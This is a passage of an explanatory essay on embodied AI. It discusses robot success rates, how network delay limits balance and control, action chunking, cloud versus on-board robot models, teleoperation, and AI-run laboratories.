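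This explains reasonably well why seeing and moving feel easy to us, but it is worse at predicting which skills will be hard to automate. Recognising faces is much older than practising law, but computers matched people on a standard face-recognition test by 2015, about eight years before they passed a bar exam. Walking is also much older than skilled use of the hands. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* notes that only primates have dense direct connections from the motor cortex to the neurons that drive the muscles. If older skills were harder to automate, robots should have become good with their hands before they could walk well. But researchers in Zurich reported in 2022 that a four-legged robot had completed a mountain hike in about the time recommended for people, while robots still struggle to handle household objects.

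The usual examples are also selective. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, and others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. These don't seem paradoxical, so they rarely come up. Even reasoning was easy to automate only when the rules were exact, as in chess. AI researchers failed for decades to automate everyday common sense.

The shortage of recorded robot experience may be a better explanation. *Open X-Embodiment* collected a million recordings, which was a lot for robotics but is little compared with the text and photographs on the internet. Walking fits this explanation too, because a simulated robot can practise for as long as its developers like, and simulators imitate hard ground much better than cloth or fruit. If data is the main problem, the gap between reasoning and movement should shrink as robots collect more experience.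 But robots may also need better hands and touch sensors.

Lorenz blames the usual robot design, still the one Brooks rejected, in which a central computer models the world and plans before it moves anything. She says this works brilliantly in factories but fails around people, whose behaviour nobody can fully anticipate. Vision-language-action models mostly replace the separate modelling and planning stages with one network, but they still control the body centrally. Their recent progress suggests that central control is not the main obstacle, at least for handling objects. Lorenz is more concerned with how robots interact with people, which the tests of transfer between bodies don't measure.

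### How good are general-purpose robots in late 2026?

A video of a robot folding laundry shows that the robot has succeeded at least once. Success rates over many attempts are more informative, but most published figures come from the developers of the robots or their software.

*LM-X* (August 2026) compares three models on seven real-world tasks, including inserting a part precisely and arranging tableware. Each model trained on the same examples of every task and then attempted it 20 times. LM-X succeeded 73.5% of the time, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 50.7%, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, 36.4%. With only 20 attempts at a task, a robot whose true success rate was 73.5% could easily succeed anywhere from 11 to 18 times.

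Robots do worse on tasks they haven't practised. *Zero-WAM* (August 2026) tests a model that uses a video of a person doing a task to control a robot's arms in the same task. In simulation, it succeeded in about 47% of attempts at seven unfamiliar tasks, compared with 17% and 11% for two other models. Stacking three blocks was the hardest of the longer tasks, and the other two models failed every attempt at it.

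The results from *LAP*, *SkelWAM* and *Zero-WAM* are all fairly close to 50%, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. This is far too low for most housework, because one failure can spoil a long job. Suppose making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, as in Wozniak's test, takes ten steps. If the robot succeeds at each step 73.5% of the time, as LM-X did on tasks it had practised, it will complete all ten about 5% of the time (0.735¹⁰). To make the coffee on half of its attempts, it would need to succeed at each step about 93% of the time. These figures assume that the robot can't recover from a mistake, so a robot that could notice a dropped spoon and pick it up would do better.

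The new models beat their competitors by wide margins, which suggests that the field is improving quickly. The margins may be larger than an independent comparison would find, because the researchers chose which competitors to include and often had to adapt them to the test.

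## What changes when the body is operated from a distance?

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Tokyo built what they called *remote-brained robots*, whose main computers stayed in the laboratory and controlled the bodies by radio. Inaba, Kagami and colleagues (2000), in *A Platform for Robotics Research Based on the Remote-Brained Robot Approach*, expected a robot with common sense to need a massively parallel computer, but it was hard to build a limber robot that had to "carry along heavy brains". Keeping the computer in the laboratory allowed the body to be light and the computer to be as large as would fit in the building. AI researchers could also use a physical robot to try out programs that they had previously run only in simulation, which Inaba (1997), in *Remote-Brained Robots*, presented as a main attraction of the approach.

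*Vision-equipped apelike robot based on the remote-brained approach* (1995) describes an early body with two arms and two legs. Its software stayed in what the researchers called the "mother environment", where later generations of robots could inherit it. *Real-time vision-based control of swing motion by a human-form robot* (1996) describes a different body, which had 16 joints and sent its camera images to the computer by radio. The computer worked out how the picture was moving and sent back target movements for the joints.

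A computer outside the robot's body can be any size, but Kagami, Inaba and Inoue (1997) still had trouble moving information between its parts fast enough. The system in *Construction and Implementation of Software Platform in Remote-Brained Robot Approach* used a network of small processors to keep up with the camera, and workstations to run the slower programs that chose what to do. Because the connection between them could carry only limited data, the small processors kept their latest results in a store close to the workstations. A program playing two-a-side robot football could then look up the ball's position without waiting for a new measurement, which was good enough for the game. The researchers left fast reflexes for later. They wanted the slower programs to hand over a complete loop, from sensor to movement, that the small processors could run unaided.

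According to *Development of a remote-brained humanoid for research on whole body action* (1998), the original, simple radio link also limited how many things a robot could do at once. Within a few years, the project had moved some of the computing back into the robot. The new version had a network of microprocessors on its body to control the motors and read the sensors.

### A mind in one place and a body in another

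*Telepresence* means operating a distant machine with the feeling of being where the machine is. *Robots for Telexistence and Telepresence*, by Oyama, Maeda and colleagues, credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with proposing it in 1979 and 1980. Minsky said his first vision of it came from Robert Heinlein's 1942 story "Waldo", whose hero lives on a satellite and runs factories on Earth through mechanical hands.

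The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the idea further in his 1978 essay "Where Am I?". In the story, surgeons move Dennett's brain to a tank in Houston and connect it by radio to his body. He looks at his brain and can't make himself believe that he is in the tank. His body then goes underground near Tulsa to recover a warhead. While it is there, the radio links fail, and he suddenly seems to be in Houston without a body.

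A story can't show that such an arrangement would work, but the distance between Houston and Tulsa would not have been the problem. The cities are roughly 700 kilometres apart, so a radio signal could make the round trip in under 5 milliseconds, which is less time than a nerve signal takes to get from a person's foot to their head.

### How long can a body wait?

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A computer 1,000 kilometres from a robot therefore adds at least 10 milliseconds to every exchange, 5 in each direction. The actual delay is longer because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays. Computing usually takes much longer than this. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports about 250 milliseconds from camera image to movement commands for a Google DeepMind system whose main model runs in the cloud.

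Whether 250 milliseconds matters depends on what the body is doing. Balancing on two legs is a demanding case, because a body that starts to fall falls faster and faster. *On Humanoid Control* (2006), a presentation about walking robots, uses the standard equation for this. Let x be the horizontal position of the body's centre of mass, h its height, a its acceleration, g the strength of gravity, and p the point on the ground where the foot's support acts. Then

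p = x − (h/g)a, which rearranges to a = (g/h)(x − p).

The further the body leans from its point of support, the harder gravity pushes it in the same direction. If nothing corrects the lean, the unstable part of the error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 1 metre up, that is 0.32 seconds, so after a delay of t seconds this part of the error has grown by a factor of e^(t/0.32).

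| Delay | Where such a delay occurs | Growth of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | One cycle of a fast controller on the robot | 1.003 times |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km of fibre, there and back | 1.03 times |
| 20 ms | An ordinary wireless or local network | 1.06 times |
| 100 ms | A person's automatic balance correction | 1.4 times |
| 250 ms | A large model in the cloud | 2.2 times |

Suppose the robot's foot lets it move its point of support 10 centimetres forwards. It can recover without taking a step only if the error, which combines the body's position and speed, is under 10 centimetres when the correction arrives. With a 20-millisecond delay, the initial error can be up to 9.4 centimetres. With a 250-millisecond delay, the limit is 4.6 centimetres, so a push that the robot would withstand under local control could knock it over.

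A stricter limit applies to a simple controller that pushes back in proportion to the position and speed it last measured. It cannot keep the body upright if its measurements are more than √(2h/g) seconds old, which is 0.45 seconds at a height of 1 metre. A more advanced controller could predict how the body has moved since the measurement, but it can't predict a shove. Shorter robots have less time because both limits are proportional to the square root of height.

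People can balance despite their slow nerves. The quickest stretch reflexes in the leg run through the spinal cord and take about 40 milliseconds. If the floor moves, the leg muscles start correcting balance after about 100 milliseconds. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes 200 milliseconds or more, so a person who had to notice each wobble and decide how to correct it would have roughly the same problem as a robot whose balance was controlled from the cloud.

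### Surgery across the Atlantic and driving on the Moon

Many useful jobs don't involve balancing. In September 2001, the surgeon Jacques Marescaux sat in New York and removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg, using a robot controlled over a fibre link. He saw the result of each hand movement after about 155 milliseconds. The cities are about 6,200 kilometres apart, so light in fibre needs at least 62 milliseconds for the round trip. Encoding and decoding the video added about 70 milliseconds. The delay was tolerable because an anaesthetised patient lies still and a surgeon can slow down. Other surgeons stood beside the patient in case the link failed.

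At the Moon's distance, most of the delay comes from the speed of light, and a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. In 1970 the Soviet Union landed Lunokhod 1, a rover that people drove from Earth. The Home Computer Advanced Course, a 1980s magazine, put its control lag at three seconds. A wheeled rover can cope with this lag because it stays where it is when its driver stops sending commands. An operator on Earth could not keep a walking robot balanced. It would fall more slowly in the Moon's weaker gravity, but the error in a body 1 metre high would still grow by a factor of e every 0.79 seconds, or about 27-fold in 2.6 seconds. A lean of 4 millimetres would become nearly 11 centimetres before a correction arrived.

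Operators can work with a long delay by making a short move and waiting to see the result, which is safe but slow. Oyama and colleagues describe another method, the *predictive display* developed by Noyes and Sheridan, which draws a computer-generated picture over the delayed camera image to show where the robot should be by now. This works as long as the surroundings match the computer's predictions.

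### Movements in batches

Engineers usually deal with delay by giving the body its own fast controller and sending it instructions less often. This suits vision-language-action models, the networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements, because they are big and slow. According to *RoboECC* (2026), a robot needs new actions more than 30 times a second, but an unoptimised model of this kind produces only three to five outputs a second.

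Part of the solution is for the model to output movements in batches, which engineers call action chunks. If a model produces 50 movements at a time and the robot makes one every 20 milliseconds, each batch lasts a second. The simplest robots carry out half the batch, stop, and wait for the next. A robot can avoid the pause by requesting a new batch while still carrying out the old one, but the two may not fit together. The old batch might take the arm over an obstacle, while the new one, based on a later image, takes it underneath. Switching halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging the two batches could send it straight into the obstacle.

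Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) proposed *real-time chunking* in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. If the next batch of movements will take six steps to arrive, the robot will have made six more movements from the old batch by then, so the program fixes the first six movements of the new batch to match them. It pulls the movements after that towards the old plan, less strongly the further ahead they are, and chooses the last ones freely. The model fills in the new plan around the fixed part, much as image software fills in a missing piece of a photograph.

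The researchers tested this method on two-armed robots controlled by Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. The tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, folding laundry and making a bed. The model took 97 milliseconds to produce each plan, and the local network added 10 to 20 more. To imitate a bigger model or a distant server, the researchers added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. With this method, the robots worked just as fast as before. With the usual stop-and-wait method, they got steadily slower as the delay grew. With a method that averaged overlapping plans, the arms shook so badly that they triggered a safety stop.

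Those 480 attempts are good evidence that a robot arm can work well with a computer a third of a second away, but they don't show the same for a body that could fall. The arms could hold their position at any time, and in most of the tasks the robot could try again after a mistake. Walking was tested only in simulation.

A robot can also move smoothly while reacting slowly, and *FASTER* (2026) criticises earlier work for neglecting this distinction. For example, a robot might send an image every half second and receive a new batch of actions 120 milliseconds later. If a cup starts to slip just after the robot takes a picture, the slip won't appear until the next one, so the robot won't respond for 620 milliseconds, even though its arm keeps moving smoothly. The average delay would be 370 milliseconds.

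Even when everything is in one room, the model is not the only source of delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) lists separate measurements for one robot. The camera's time stamp was 18 milliseconds behind the real scene, and the image took another 33 milliseconds to reach the computer. The model took 62 milliseconds, and the robot took 15 to follow a command. The total is about 127 milliseconds, and the model accounts for less than half of it. Moving the computer 1,000 kilometres away would add 10 milliseconds of signal travel through fibre, or about 8%.

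A remote computer's answer is already out of date when it reaches the robot. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) lists this among the problems with moving computation to the cloud, along with variable delays and lost messages. The robot's own movement makes the problem worse, because "30 centimetres ahead" refers to a different place once the robot has rolled forwards. The mobile robot in *Pixel* (2026) records its position when it sends each request and uses that to convert the answer into fixed positions in the room. If it finishes one batch of movements before the next arrives, it holds its position.

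Delay can still slow ordinary jobs. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) tested this by delaying the replies to a parcel-handling robot. Between 100 and 200 milliseconds of delay, each extra millisecond added about 7 milliseconds to the time per parcel, as if the robot waited for the computer seven times per parcel. If a parcel took ten seconds, 100 milliseconds of extra delay would reduce the number handled by about 7%. A warehouse operator might accept that loss in return for a better model. Black and colleagues, however, found no loss with different robots and tasks.

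### Where do current systems put the computer?

In the 2025 version of *Gemini Robotics*, the large model in the cloud responds in under 160 milliseconds, a delay its developers cut from several seconds. A smaller decoder on the robot turns each response into a batch of movements. The robot makes 50 movements a second, but information from its camera takes a quarter of a second to affect them, so each batch has to cover at least 12 or 13 movements to keep the robot moving during the delay.

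*Helix*, also from 2025 and built by the robotics company Figure, runs entirely on the robot. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instructions seven to nine times a second. A second network, with 80 million parameters, uses the latest interpretation and new camera images to set the position of the upper body 200 times a second. Each network runs on its own low-power chip. The smaller network always works from a slightly outdated interpretation, so Figure trained it on interpretations that were equally out of date.

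In 2026 Figure added a third level for walking. According to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*, a network with only 10 million parameters controls balance and contact 1,000 times a second. It learned in simulation from more than 1,000 hours of human movement. In Figure's video, a robot spends four minutes emptying and reloading a dishwasher, and closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic.

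Google DeepMind now offers both arrangements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a main model that controls a complete humanoid as it walks, crouches and picks things up. The company also has a separate on-device model, because many robots have to work without a network connection or its delays. Parada gave much the same reason for the first on-device version in 2025.

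Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes the smaller model as competitive with larger ones on familiar tasks but limited on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints. After extra training on two new robots, it succeeded in 53% and 76% of attempts, compared with 7% and 33% for its predecessor. The company has tested it mainly on standing two-armed robots, and recommends separate low-level controllers for balance and force. Even with the larger model, the robots are slow, and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

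| System | Main model runs | Published timing | Stays on the robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Gemini Robotics* | In the cloud | About 250 ms from image to movement commands | Decoder and motor control |
| π0.5, as tested by Black and colleagues | On a nearby computer | 97 ms for the model, 10–20 ms for the network | Motor control |
| Helix, from Figure | On the robot | 7–9 interpretations and 200 movements a second | Everything |
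| On-Device 2, from Google DeepMind | On the robot | None in its model card | Everything |

The timings are not directly comparable, because a robot can make 200 movements a second and still be slow to notice a falling cup. But all the designs separate slow interpretation from fast control, and none of those in the table sends each balance correction through a distant computer. In *Pixel*, the large model can run on a laptop attached to the robot or on a remote machine, but whole-body control stays on the robot either way. The octopus is similar in that its brain chooses what to do and its arms work out much of the movement.

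### What does a remote computer gain?

A remote computer can be as heavy and use as much power as its owner can afford. Figure rates the battery in its Figure 03 robot at 2.3 kilowatt-hours and about five hours of use, which implies an average of 460 watts for the whole robot. Adding one H100 chip to the robot, at its full 700 watts, would raise this to 1,160 watts and empty the battery in under two hours. A server with eight of these chips uses around 10 kilowatts and, if the robot could carry it, would empty the battery in 13 minutes. Adding 20 watts, the power a human brain uses, would shorten the five hours by about 12 minutes.

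A robot's battery limits the size of its on-board model, but Helix already runs a 7-billion-parameter model on two low-power chips, and chips are getting more efficient. On-board models may still be smaller than remote ones, because developers can also use better chips to build larger remote models.

One computer can also run many bodies. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes a local server that runs the models for a factory's robots, processing the part that interprets images separately from the part that generates movements. If a model takes 100 milliseconds to produce a batch of movements and each robot needs one every half second, a single copy can serve five robots in turn. The robots have to queue, and they wait longer at busy moments. This added delay is one reason to keep the server in the same building, where the network adds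 little more.

Many robots controlled by one system can pool their experience, but so can robots with their own computers, by uploading their recordings overnight and downloading an improved model in the morning. Remote control makes pooling immediate. It also lets one system coordinate several bodies during a job, which is useful if two robots are carrying the same table.

### What does it lose?

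A remotely controlled robot can be no more reliable than its connection, and a lift or a thick wall can interrupt a radio signal. Holding still when the signal drops is safe for a robot arm on a bench, but less safe for a humanoid carrying boiling water down a staircase. A robot that might lose contact therefore needs enough intelligence on board to finish or abandon its task. How much it needs depends on the job, and a robot assisting a nurse could need quite a lot.

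Bandwidth mainly limits what a remote robot can send back to its operator. Sending a 32-bit target to each of 35 joints 50 times a second takes only 56 kilobits a second. Oyama and colleagues report that in 1999 a Japanese company developed a humanoid, the tmsuk04, that people could operate over a 64-kilobit mobile phone connection. But one uncompressed high-definition camera produces about 1.5 gigabits a second, more than 26,000 times as much as the commands. Compression can reduce this to a few megabits a second, but it takes time, as it did in the transatlantic operation, and it may blur small details that a hand needs. Touch sensors and extra cameras add more data.

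The link also gives attackers a way in. In 2015, security researchers at the University of Washington took over a remotely operated surgical robot in experiments without patients. They delayed and altered the surgeon's commands and repeatedly triggered the robot's emergency stop. Encryption protects against altered commands, but not against jamming. A robot with its own computer gives attackers fewer ways in, though most still accept software updates. If one system controls a thousand bodies, an attacker who breaks into it can control all of them, and a mistake in its software would affect them all.

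### People as the remote computer

In 2026, the most capable remote brain for a robot is often a person. In *teleoperation*, someone wears a headset or moves a pair of master arms, and the robot copies the movements. Oyama and colleagues describe Greenman, a 1980s US Navy robot that beginners could use for handling tasks without training, even though it had simple claws and no sense of touch. The robot's shape let them use the skills they had built over a lifetime of using their own arms.

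Developers now record teleoperation sessions to train vision-language-action models. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings from several operators and robots. To pair the recordings with written instructions, the company showed clips to another AI model and asked what someone could have said to the robot to produce that behaviour.

Five hundred hours would take one operator about 62 eight-hour days. Figure says this is less than 5% of the size of earlier datasets for such models, but each hour of data still takes an hour of human labour. The operator's limitations also affect the recordings. A person who can't feel the tomato through the robot's fingers will grip it cautiously or squash it, and the network will learn to do the same. A person working with a delay will pause to see what has happened, and the network will learn those pauses too.

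Teleoperation makes some demonstrations hard to interpret, because a robot with a hidden human operator looks just like one acting on its own. Some companies openly combine human and autonomous control. In 2025 the robot maker 1X announced that its staff could steer a customer's household humanoid through chores it hadn't learned. The company gets training data and the customer gets the chores done, but a stranger can see into the house.

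The operator doesn't have to move. Scientific American's *Monkey Think, Robot Do* describes a 2008 experiment in which signals from a rhesus monkey's brain controlled a human-like robot. Unlike Dennett in his story, the monkey kept its own body, in which its brain had developed. People who operate robots also keep theirs. Their success shows that a brain can use a distant body well, but not that it could have learned to do so without first having a nearer one.

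### Laboratories as bodies

AI systems can also act on the physical world through equipment that looks nothing like an animal. Daniil Boiko and colleagues reported in 2023 that Coscientist, a program based on GPT-4, planned chemical reactions from a plain-English request. It searched for information, wrote instructions for a machine that measures and mixes liquids, and produced the intended compounds. People still carried the sample plates from one machine to another.

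The tasks have since become longer. In February 2026, OpenAI reported using GPT-5 with an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making proteins with cell contents instead of living cells. The model proposed a set of mixtures, the laboratory's robots tested them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, the cost had fallen by 40%.

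This is a sensorimotor loop in which each cycle lasts hours or days, so a network delay of 250 milliseconds makes no difference, and the equipment doesn't have to keep its balance while the model computes. People have arranged the work so that every sample sits in a known position in a standard plate, which makes up for the precision that a robot hand lacks. This arrangement also restricts what the system can do. It can vary the ingredients in a plate, but a person has to clean up a spill on the floor.

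An AI that works through remote equipment also has a narrow view of the world. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which uses AI to choose recipes and robots to heat powders, announced in 2023 that it had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined its X-ray measurements and argued that the software had misread many of them and that the lab had probably made no new materials. The system had almost no other information about its products. A chemist in the room would have had the same X-ray patterns, so being there would not have settled the matter, but experienced chemists did notice the problem.

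### Is a borrowed body still a body?

A definition of general intelligence that includes making coffee still requires a machine in the kitchen. If that machine is operated remotely, the part that most needs to be on board is the fast controller, which can be small. Figure's balance network has 10 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the vision-language model in the first Helix. Nearly all the rest of the computation could run in another building, if the connection is good and the robot can operate safely on its own for a while when it isn't.

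Remote operation mostly changes where the brain is. The system still acts, senses the result and acts again, which would satisfy Brooks's demand for real robots and Harnad's for a connection between words and things. It would not satisfy people who think intelligence depends on being able to die, because if the robot falls down the stairs, the computer controlling it is unharmed and can connect to another robot.

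Remote operation weakens the idea that each mind needs a body of its own. A system could use a humanoid for ten minutes, a chemistry laboratory for a week, and no body while it worked on a proof. It would need to learn how each body behaves, as the transfer experiments with unfamiliar robots show, and somebody would have to build and maintain the bodies. For an engineer, the body then becomes equipment that the system needs for certain jobs.

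Dennett's broken radio link suggests a way to tell which abilities belong to the robot and which to the remote computer. If the link failed while it was making coffee, a well-designed robot would stay on its feet and put the kettle down. The computer couldn't finish the coffee, but it could continue any work that didn't need hands.
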